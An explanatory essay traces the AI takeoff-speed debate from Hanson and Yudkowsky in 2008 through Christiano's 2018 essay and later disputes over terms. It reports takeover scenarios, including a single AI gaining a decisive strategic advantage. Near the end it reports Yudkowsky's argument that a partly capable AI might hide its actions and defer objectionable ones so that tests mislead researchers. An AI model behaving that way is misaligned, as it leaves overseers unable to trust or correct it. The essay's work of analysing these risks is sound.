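# Continuous but fast AI takeoff: how later writers revised the gradualism of 2008

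## What the gradualists of 2008 claimed

An AI takeoff is the period in which the influence of artificial intelligence on the world grows from small to dominant. People who study the future of AI disagree about how long it would last, how smooth progress would be, and whether one project or a whole economy would drive it. Their answers affect how to prepare. During a takeoff lasting years, engineers could test weaker systems first and governments could respond to what they see, but if it lasted a week, any protections would have to be in place beforehand.

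The best-known argument about AI takeoff took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's position is now called gradualism, the view that AI capability and impact grow through many steps spread over many actors, without one decisive jump. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one project or machine rapidly outgrows the rest of the world.

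*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, later described the AI researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradualism. Christiano's 2018 essay revisited some of Hanson's arguments. Hanson's case combined several independent claims, and separating them makes it easier to see what Christiano took over.

### Takeoff, timelines and continuity

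Timelines are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, which is a separate question from how long the takeoff will last. Someone can consistently believe that human-level AI is eighty years away and that it will take two years to transform the world once it arrives.

Speed and continuity are also separate. Progress is continuous when each advance is close to the earlier trend, however steep. A discontinuity is an advance well above the trend, and its size is how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals.

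```
  Steep but continuous          Slow but discontinuous

  |             *               |
  |             *               |             * *
  |            *                |         * *
  |           *                 |
  |         *                   |
  |      * *                    |     * *
  | * * *                       | * *
  +----------------> time       +----------------> time
```

An argument that AI will advance without jumps doesn't settle whether it will advance quickly. A quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but there is no discontinuity, because anyone with the first few months of data could have predicted the rest. A slow process can also have a discontinuity. If a quantity rises by one unit a year, gains twenty units in a single step, and then goes back to one unit a year, that step is a discontinuity of twenty years.

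### Many small insights

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. Tool A speeds up work on tool B, B on C, and C on A. The company sells nothing but a few minor patents and keeps its other improvements to itself, round after round, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that were large and sustained enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

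Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools and then led a skilled team on that plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start in self-improving tools, the team did not pull ahead of everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

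The example shows that a prescient team with good tools can fail to pull far ahead of its competitors. It shows less about AI, because Engelbart's tools left their users' minds unchanged. Yudkowsky made this objection at once. He cared about how directly a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor itself, and he thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to count.

In his closing post, *Wrapping Up*, Hanson made the claim more precise. He divided an AI system into architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and content, the mass of small modular ones. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share standards and copy from each other, the whole AI sector may grow very quickly while no single project gets far ahead. A project could pull far ahead only with a dense series of powerful architectural insights, each just good enough to lead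 it to the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought this nowhere near enough, because he estimated that an unimportant AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He pictured some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, with more growth after that. Neither man had much evidence in 2008 about how many large insights AI research still had to find or how quickly they would come.

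### One machine against the rest of the world

In an early post called *Setting the Stage*, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

Those numbers apply only to the sudden and unannounced rise of a single AI system that people programmed directly instead of copying a brain. A world in which thousands of competing AIs transformed the economy in eighteen months would not count. So Hanson's 1% is not his probability of a very fast takeoff, which could be high.

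His reasons for doubting a lone winner came from history. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), written a few months before the debate, Hanson argued that the gains to whoever starts a new era of growth have shrunk each time. He suggested three causes:

- The economy now doubles within fewer human generations. If a pioneer's head start lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time, it covers fewer generations than it used to.
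- People have become better at sharing information, so a good idea can spread without its first owners having to displace everyone else.
- Economies have become interdependent. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe; Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

Hanson admitted that the point about generations depends on how long a generation lasts, and for software that can be copied in minutes it could easily support the opposite conclusion. Information sharing is also open to doubt. A commenter under the post objected that farming and industrial methods are easy to reverse-engineer, whereas an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server. Interdependence seems the strongest of the three points when applied to AI, because a project that buys chips, power and data from others passes some of its gains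 on to them.

Yudkowsky had another reply, which limits Hanson's conclusion even if Hanson was right about locality. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs together will not race ahead of humans. Hanson answered that AIs would depend on institutions such as property rights to keep peace among themselves, and would find it hard to strip humans of their rights without endangering those same institutions. His answer is a claim about politics and law that gradual progress does not guarantee.

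### When machine intelligence would arrive

The long time scales in Hanson's writing are mostly about when machine intelligence will arrive. In *Setting the Stage*, he said he thought both men agreed that it would more likely than not appear within a century, although progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. He expected hand-coded AI to take many decades to succeed, based on the opinions of most older AI researchers and the field's apparent pace.

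Hanson thought brain emulation was closer, at two to six decades away. Emulation means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer, so that the model responds as the original would. The approach was attractive because nobody would need to understand how intelligence works. Engineers would need fast hardware, good scans, and accurate models of each type of brain cell, and Hanson thought ordinary progress would supply all of these in time.

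His forecast that brain emulation would come first has held up poorly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. But that forecast can be judged separately from his argument about many small insights and from what he expected to happen to the economy afterwards.

### The growth-mode forecast

Hanson estimated the speed of the change from economic history. He divided the human past into growth modes, eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady interval. He explained the idea to general readers in 2008 in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article that gives the following figures.

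| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |
| Next mode (forecast) | a week to a month | 60- to 250-fold | |

Hanson expected smooth growth within an era. A complex device has thousands of parts, so improving one of them helps the whole only a little, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made. He noted that no individual technology had much noticeable effect on world output between 1950 and 2003, despite enormous technical change. He expected abrupt change between eras, when one of a very few innovations changes the growth rate itself. Each past switch had taken much less time than the economy took to double in the era before it. The switch to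 farming took a few millennia, and the switch to industry took a few centuries.

If the next switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, scaled to the faster modern economy, world output would begin to double annually within three years of noticeably departing from its usual fluctuations. It might grow a million-fold within two more years. A switch like the one to farming would be even more sudden.

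The forecast doubling time of "a week to a month" is faster than the stated speed-ups imply, since fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. The technical paper behind the forecast, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), probably explains the difference. Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output reaching back two million years. In the version he preferred, the industrial mode had an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world was still approaching. He applied the speed-ups that the same model found between earlier modes to that figure, and got candidate doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

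To illustrate what living through such a transition would look like, the paper works through an example. Hanson supposed that the new mode first had a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raised that year's growth rate by 6% over its previous level (for example, from 4.7% to about 5%). The year before, the effect was below 0.4%. Statisticians might argue at first over whether anything had happened, but by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040.

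Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions with the twentieth century. One version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted 22-fold, mainly because it placed the full arrival of the industrial mode around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such models are less reliable about timing than about growth rates. The larger weakness is that three modes provide only two transitions to generalise from, and the earliest figures rest on rough guesses about prehistoric population.

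*Phase transitions and AGI*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, leans towards the economist Michael Kremer's rival explanation of the same history, in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. In this explanation, growth accelerated along a single hyperbolic curve, with no separate modes, until birth rates fell in the twentieth century. Hanson had tried a hyperbola, and its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his own models. But his models had more adjustable parameters, so a closer fit was expected.

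Hanson was not very confident in the forecast. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the sequence of exponentials failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that between 1/4 and 1/2.

Hanson proposed a mechanism as well as a pattern. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace most human labour would affect nearly everything at once. Factories could produce these machines much faster than families and schools can raise people. The cost of each machine would then fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a growing computer industry would make computing improve faster still. Hanson stressed that none of this depends on how quickly the machines become more intelligent. It would be enough for them to do most mental work as well as people, even if they never got any smarter. His fast transition therefore does not need an intelligence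 explosion, the accelerating progress that would come from AI systems improving AI.

### How summaries made Hanson's takeoff slow

These passages describe a long wait followed by a short upheaval. Hanson's earlier article *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) estimated from historical trends that the economy might enter a fast mode in roughly another century and a half. The upheaval "would take a few years at most", according to *Outside View of Singularity*. In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson still described a transition lasting several years, sometime in the next century, to global growth two or three orders of magnitude faster.

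Later accounts have tended to merge the two. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with various people inventing and improving things "over the course of decades or centuries". This is a fair description of those older revolutions and of the many people involved, but the timescale is too long for Hanson's AI transition by a factor of ten or more. He used the older revolutions as his models but scaled down their length, because each had been much quicker than the one before.

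In 2008 Hanson already expected the economic change to take a few years, so the summary is misleading if it suggests that later gradualists gave up a slow takeoff for a fast one. He also expected a break in the growth trend, from an economy that doubles every 15 years to one that doubles every month, and he called this a "societal discontinuity". But he thought it very unlikely that a single machine would jump ahead of everybody else.

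### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson was extending a curve past the point where its causes would change. All the growth in the historical record came from human brains of more or less fixed design. People invented writing, science and computers, but they could not rewrite the brain that did the inventing. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could install it in itself and be a better inventor for the next problem. In a post called *Hard Takeoff* he compared this to reinvesting the returns on a bond. An investor who spends the returns gains a constant amount each year, y = m·t, while one who reinvests them gains in proportion to what is already there, dy/dt = m·y, which gives exponential growth. Human progress was roughly exponential with a constant brain behind it, so he expected that once an AI could improve itself, progress would either fizzle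 out or become far steeper. He compared the threshold to that of a nuclear pile, where a reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows without limit if it leads to 1.0006. He thought a gentle rise would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he saw no reason to expect one.

He also listed ways a system's abilities might jump even if it didn't rewrite itself. An AI that was improving slowly could rent or seize thousands of times more hardware in minutes, while the brains of human ancestors took some five million years to grow fivefold. Computer chips already ran millions of times faster than neurons fire, so the first program to think well might think very quickly. He also took the step from chimpanzee to human as weak evidence that a modest change in a brain can greatly increase what its owner can do. He used "fast" to mean a takeoff that lasted weeks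 or hours. He declined to forecast a precise curve because he thought bottlenecks and lucky finds would make any such mathematics unreliable, and he claimed only that progress would speed up enormously and in one place.

Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. He replied that dozens of factors in a real economy speed one another up, and the usual result is ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can make a model go to infinity by picking two factors that reinforce each other and leaving out diminishing returns. For a real foom, the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything working against it. This is a good objection to treating the bond comparison as a forecast, but it does not show that the loop would be weak in AI. It also does not answer Yudkowsky's complaint that the historical data all come from unmodified human brains.

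Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on duration than their reputations suggest. Near the end of the exchange, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff and would work just as well with a foom lasting two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. They were now discussing a process of a few years, and arguing about whether outsiders would notice it and be able to do anything. Ten days earlier, Yudkowsky had said that most people who objected to his scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

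### Bostrom's three durations

Later writers reacted to labels that came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, reports that he sorted takeoffs into three bands by how long machine intelligence takes to go from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He also marked a "crossover", the point after which most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI itself. He did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought readers should take the faster ones seriously.

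On Bostrom's scale, Hanson's transition of a few years is moderate, and so is the two-year foom that Yudkowsky was willing to accept, though Hanson expected a whole economy to accelerate and Yudkowsky a single machine. Bostrom measures from when a machine reaches human level, while Hanson measures from when world growth visibly leaves its trend, which could be earlier or later. Christiano's 2018 essay redefined "slow takeoff" in terms of how quickly world output doubles, so a transition of only a few years can qualify as slow.

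## What the 2018 slow-takeoff essay kept and what it dropped

Christiano's essay came out four months after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. This program for the board game Go had restarted the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from human experts' games, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned only by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level in three days and was the strongest version up to then.

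Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, a capable AI would depend on accumulated knowledge of each subject and on special-purpose components from many companies. But DeepMind got a better program by discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. One laboratory's lead didn't fit Hanson's picture either. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it was because Google had chips that others could not get, DeepMind had rare expertise, or both. He was also impressed by the speed of progress. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without rewriting themselves. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against gains that fast.

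Hanson replied the same month. He still doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. Most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and he thought one new tool was little evidence of how complicated a broadly capable system would have to be.

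AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a system can do without much human knowledge in a game with fixed rules, where it can play itself as often as it likes and always find out who won. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. Very little work in the economy has these features, so the program did not settle the question Hanson cared about. But his reply was hard to refute with any single success, because each one could count as just one more tool. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he said what evidence could change his mind. This included examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, and signs of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

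The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. Both models combined a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power, and beat many specialised programs without extra training for the task. They are a harder case for Hanson than Go was, because text covers a very wide range of tasks.

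Christiano explained AlphaGo differently. In an online chat about the slow-takeoff essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he attributed AlphaGo's jump to money. Zen, an earlier Go program, was mostly the work of a single programmer. Christiano expected a leap when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individuals, and he thought this one equalled a few years of ordinary progress. He proposed checking this by plotting Elo, a rating of playing strength, against time or research spending. He guessed that the earlier trend would roughly hold, though he said he did not know the history in much detail. On this account, the program's design hardly matters, so Christiano could accept that a simple architecture had beaten centuries of human knowledge and still expect smooth progress wherever many well-funded groups were already competing.

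### The central argument

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The core of the case is short:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build it first.
2. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world. Economic growth would be almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
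3. So incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI has already transformed.

To get from the first step to the third, somebody must also want to build and use the weaker system, and the essay relies on profit as the motive. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would have bought a less capable system that could still transform the world. Its owner would have made enormous profits for those six months, so investors would have had strong reason to fund it. Christiano applied the same reasoning to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. If an AGI could provide such a lead, a rival could earlier have spent less to gain a fairly large military advantage and used it to take the developer's assets.

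Competing developers also trade off cost, speed and generality in their designs. The most useful systems that anyone can build at each level of cost form a frontier, which these developers push outwards a little at a time. One reader summarised the essay as claiming that this frontier moves continuously, which makes sudden leaps in the available AI unlikely, and Christiano confirmed that this was his position. He used it to argue against the idea that AI might change abruptly once it could learn anything at all. If such generality is very useful, designers will want it as early as possible and will accept a slow and expensive system to get it. The first general systems would then be poor and improve from there.

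To illustrate the gap, Christiano wrote that AI good enough for 50% annual growth would come before AI good enough for 100%. He thought the two were probably years apart, rather than months or decades.

The first step is hard to deny, and the argument depends mostly on the second. Yudkowsky's main objection in 2021 was that having most of a technology does not bring most of its effects. He asked which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their Flyer. He thought one could always find a precursor in hindsight that made the history seem gradual, but that the precursor might have had no effect on the world.

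Christiano answered that he had no strong view about precursors containing 90% of the technology. His claim was about what earlier systems could do. If an AI can foom in a day, a system built years earlier could have foomed in a month, and would have done so first. This avoids the Bitcoin example, which is about how many of the ideas already existed. But it assumes that performance on the relevant task rises through the intermediate levels slowly enough for someone to use them, which Yudkowsky denied. Much of the essay deals with reasons for expecting AI to skip those levels, such as the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans.

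The two men also disagreed about how thoroughly investors search. Yudkowsky thought the argument required a world without secrets, in which nobody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial path to AGI before others had spent a hundred million on it. He thought important inventions often come from the edge of a big field, where few people are looking. The Wright brothers spent a tiny amount compared with what the world spent on transport. When a small team at DeepMind built AlphaGo, many companies were investing in better software, but hardly anyone was trying to build that kind of program.

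Christiano expected AGI to be different because of the amount of money involved. In 2021 he put annual research spending at around $10 billion on AI and $100 billion on computer hardware, and he expected trillions by the time AI was transforming the economy. He also thought the system that finally mattered would be an ordinary example of what the industry was already selling. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. His forecast of continuity therefore depends on how the industry develops, since heavy investment could make sudden leads rare once it is in place, but a very rapid rise in investment could itself produce a jump.

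### Larger impact, sooner

One section of the essay is headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano thought people who expected a fast takeoff and people who expected a slow one mostly agreed about the world after superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and disagreed about the world just before it. In the fast scenario he described, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, and weaker AI matters little by comparison. In the slow scenario, weaker AI has already changed a great deal by the time superintelligence arrives.

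Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2050 whether takeoff is fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, the economy of 2049 might look much like that of 2045, whereas in a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems would already have made growth several times faster by 2049. AI would therefore have a larger effect in every year shortly before 2050 if takeoff were slow.

Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to say, as Christiano did, that slow takeoff means large effects come earlier, because this holds the arrival date of superintelligence fixed. Whatever makes someone expect a fast takeoff may also make them expect an earlier one. If superintelligence arrived suddenly in 2040, AI would have transformed the world long before the slow scenario got going, so slow takeoff could mean a later impact, counted from today. Christiano's statement holds if one counts back from superintelligence, which is the natural choice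 for someone asking what warning there will be. It does not show that someone who expects a slow takeoff should expect large effects at an earlier calendar date.

Yudkowsky also rejected the essay's description of his side. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth. The disagreement was therefore sharper than the essay suggested, since Christiano predicted visible economic upheaval before the most dangerous systems and Yudkowsky thought there might be none.

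### An intelligence explosion without a jump

Christiano's 2018 essay argued for slow takeoff, but he still thought an intelligence explosion very likely. He denied only that it would start suddenly. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and that the mediocre version will already have sped up research.

In the 2021 exchange Christiano described how this might go. At some point AI systems make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast, with all the real bottlenecks included. It may take only six more months for them to double the speed again, then three, and so on. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one takes half as long as the last, the total time approaches 24 months however many doublings there are. The curve is a hyperbola:

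y(t) = 1 / (T − t)

Here y is the speed of research, t is the time elapsed, and T is the time at which the formula reaches infinity, which is 24 months in this example. Physical limits would stop a real process well before T, but until they did, growth would be explosive without any discontinuity.

Christiano also argued that progress would accelerate quickly, but over years, as AI overtook human researchers. Total progress is the sum of human and AI contributions, and the AI contribution grows faster. If humans contribute 100 units of progress every year and AI systems contribute 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 units in successive years, the totals are 125, 150, 200, 300 and 500. Annual progress therefore rises by 20%, 33%, 50% and then 67%. The change takes years because even a contribution that doubles every year needs years to grow from a minor share to nearly all of the total.

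Christiano estimated that AI systems would take about a year to become twice as impactful around the time they overtook people. He saw no reason why they would overtake people only once they could double their abilities in ten seconds, since AI that improved at roughly the human pace would have taken the lead earlier. This argument assumes that AI passes through the intermediate speeds. Yudkowsky did not accept that assumption, and he repeated his 2008 comparison with a nuclear pile at its critical point.

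Yudkowsky also did not know what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve, or how much the quality or revenue of AI output rises for a fixed investment. Both are measurable, but Yudkowsky was not convinced that the first had anything to do with what mattered. Progress can be smooth on one measure and jump on another, so a prediction of continuous progress means little without a specified measure.

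Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely in one situation. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and one day changed their minds, all the improvement they had held back could come at once.

### Hanson's claims after ten years

In the discussion that followed the essay, Christiano called Hanson a central example of someone who believes in slow takeoff. Another participant had pointed out that some people use the phrase to mean there will never be explosive change. Christiano replied that few people who think about the subject hold that position, and that Hanson does not. He evidently did not think Hanson was predicting a transition that would last for generations.

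But Christiano dropped most of Hanson's detailed supporting arguments, such as the claim that intelligence is messy and has many parts. He disagreed with many of them, considered them irrelevant to the conclusion about takeoff, and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the case.

| Claim | Hanson in 2008 | Christiano in 2018 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Smooth growth within each era, with an abrupt switch between eras | Continuous acceleration throughout | Kept and extended |
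| Many actors | A whole economy of AIs and firms, with no lone winner | The wider economy or a large firm, under close competition | Kept in a weaker form |
| Many small parts | A capable AI needs thousands of small insights | The argument works without this | Dropped as a premise |
| Emulation first | Brain emulations in two to six decades, before hand-coded AI | No role in the argument | Dropped |
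| Arrival date | More likely than not within a century | No particular date needed | Separated from takeoff |
| Length of the transition | A few years | A few years | Kept |
| Danger | AIs would have reasons to keep the institutions that protect humans | People could easily fail to prepare, with fatal results | Taken more seriously |

Christiano was more of a gradualist than Hanson in one respect. Hanson had predicted a break between growth modes, while Christiano pictured growth that keeps accelerating along one curve, with AI bringing the next and steepest part of an old trend.

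Christiano's version allows more concentration than Hanson's. His "slow" scenario could take place inside one big company. In 2021 he suggested that Google, which was then around 1% of the American economy, and its peers might together grow to 10 or 20%. His forecast allows for a handful of giant companies, provided that none could leap from an ordinary position to world domination.

The explanation for why a lone project would not pull far ahead also changed. Hanson argued that such a project cannot make all the parts it needs, because they come from thousands of other people. Christiano allows that it may be able to make everything, but expects that somebody else will already have built a system nearly as good and be earning money from it. AlphaGo Zero and the GPT models count against Hanson's account much more than Christiano's, since they showed how far a simple design could go. Christiano's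 account depends on developers being close together in capability and knowing roughly what their rivals can do, so a long period of successful secrecy would weaken it more than Hanson's.

Christiano believed that past AI applications had depended relatively little on single key insights, and he used this to argue against the idea that AGI lacked only one ingredient. He thus kept Hanson's point about small improvements as supporting evidence about AI research, but his argument no longer required the finished system to be a collection of specialised parts.

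Christiano was also less certain about takeoff speed than Hanson had been about a related question. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In a separate discussion, he gave about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and a 10 to 20% chance of the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagined. Hanson's figure of less than 1% was for a narrower event, so the numbers do not measure a change of opinion on the same question. Still, anyone who took Christiano's estimates seriously would have to plan for both fast and slow takeoffs.

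### The word "slow"

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, liked the essay but objected to the term "slow takeoff." It made him think of science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades or centuries and society has had plenty of time to adapt. Christiano was describing a process of a few years, and said that time would be short. Readers used to Bostrom's labels would also expect a much longer takeoff than Christiano meant.

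Another participant doubted that the disagreement was about duration. He often summarised the position of Yudkowsky's institute as the view that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of its development, which is not obviously shorter than Christiano's few years. He thought the institute disagreed with Christiano mainly about whether some earlier system would have nearly all the strategically important abilities of AGI, and with Hanson perhaps about whether AGI would be a distinct product that somebody invents at a particular time and place. If he is right, the labels "fast" and "slow" emphasise duration, the point on which the three sides differ least.

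The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff stayed in use, and people kept objecting to them. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (September 2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon explained that he had long misread "slow" as meaning a takeoff that takes more calendar time. Christiano happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later arrival of advanced AI, which made the two easy to confuse. Raemon thought a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner, because AI would speed up its own development throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously uses AI for that until near the end. He worried most that policymakers, who were beginning to pay attention, could take "slow" to mean they had extra time.

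He suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". He would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" but expected people to find them too long. LessWrong's reference page *AI Takeoff* uses "soft" for a takeoff lasting years or decades and "hard" for one lasting minutes, days or months, so that pair also refers at least partly to duration.

Several people wanted to know how long the world would have between the first AI capable of transforming it and AI far beyond human level, which "smooth" doesn't specify. One critic of Raemon's proposal imagined that superintelligence needs a training run of 10³⁴ computing operations and the first transformative AI needs 3 × 10³³. Developers would then have to scale up only about threefold, and might do so in a year. Progress would be smooth throughout, but the takeoff would still be very short. It could also be decades away if computing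 power on that scale took decades to build. The critic preferred to describe takeoffs as long or short, but others found "short takeoff" too easy to confuse with "short timelines". Someone else proposed stating the unit, as in "a months-long takeoff" or "a years-long takeoff", which is clumsy but hard to misunderstand.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a continuous but fast takeoff to the slope of Mount Everest. Each point on the slope is close in height to the points next to it, but skiing down would still be dangerous.

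### Warning and preparation

The revision changed the future that people working on AI safety had to plan for. Christiano wrote that if takeoff was slow in his sense, then well before AI could kill everyone, it would be obvious that AI was going to transform the world. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand what was happening and respond. But all this would take only a few years in a rapidly changing world, and he warned that without preparation "we could easily drop the ball".

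Christiano contrasted slow takeoff with the world some plans assume, which is much like that of 2018 except that one group is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Someone planning for that world might concentrate on the one leading project and on getting its design right in advance. In Christiano's scenario, the leading project has strong competitors, governments are already alarmed, and weaker AI systems are available to study and to help with the work.

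The change also removed a reason for reassurance. One reader said he normally took "slow takeoff" to imply that ordinary institutions would be able to cope. Hanson had encouraged a similar view in 2008 by arguing that AIs would have a reason to preserve the laws and property rights that protect people. Christiano's argument for continuity includes no such reason, and it allows for many companies advancing together, in small steps, towards systems that none of them can control.

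Calendar time may be a poor measure of how much preparation is possible. A participant in the discussion proposed measuring the time safety researchers would have both in years and in doublings of the economy, and Christiano agreed that the distinction was useful. A three-year testing programme covers less than one doubling if output doubles every four years, but three doublings if it doubles every year. By the end, the systems being tested might be long out of date. But if AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, researchers could do a lot of work in a short period. The outcome depends on how much of the work AI can do and how much has to wait for human judgment or slow experiments.

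*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* (2020) concludes that a slow takeoff is likelier to end well on the whole but is not unambiguously safer. It predicts that AI will have caused massive economic and technological changes, and probably social ones, before it becomes an extreme danger. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the case for advanced AI coming soon but then taking longer to become extremely powerful. Its writers found the case stronger than they had expected, and they thought that if it was wrong, it might be very important to convince people at OpenAI of that.

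Yudkowsky doubted that the warnings would do much good. He pointed out that Covid-19 came in fairly predictable waves, yet governments were not even discussing measures that seemed obvious to him, such as building many more vaccine factories. He also doubted that weaker AI systems would reveal the dangers of stronger ones. A system that partly understood its situation might avoid some of the actions its operators would object to, and they would probably take this as a sign of good behaviour. A system that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to put off actions that a system able to hide everything would have a reason to take. Experiments on the weaker system could then mislead researchers about the stronger one, even if the underlying ability had improved only slightly.

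Engineers learn from a weaker system to the extent that its failures resemble those of the next one, and a smooth rise in capability does not ensure that resemblance. This seriously limits the benefit Christiano described. A smooth rise still gives engineers more systems to examine, and more chances to find out where the failures differ, than they would have if the first powerful AI appeared without close predecessors.

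A slow takeoff also brings its own difficulties. One commenter argued that in a fast takeoff, a safe AI would face only human opponents and would need only enough capability to stop dangerous AIs from being built. In a slow takeoff, it would have to compete with other advanced AIs already in use, some of them probably unsafe, and any capability its makers gave up for safety could put it at a disadvantage. Christiano agreed that neither situation was strictly easier. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast, and he thought it reasonable to put more hope in one plan that works across several simple scenarios than in a collection of plans that each suit one.

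## How often technology has jumped ahead of trend

Christiano's argument starts from a general claim about technology, that somebody will build a slightly worse version first. If such versions usually make progress steady, the history of technology should contain few sudden leaps. AI Impacts spent several years checking this. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) collected cases in which a technology might have jumped far ahead of its earlier trend, to learn how surprising it would be if AI did the same.

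### How the researchers measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the organization gathered around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities by asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to people, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that it also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. AI Impacts then looked for data on the suggestions, but never started or never finished investigating about fifty.

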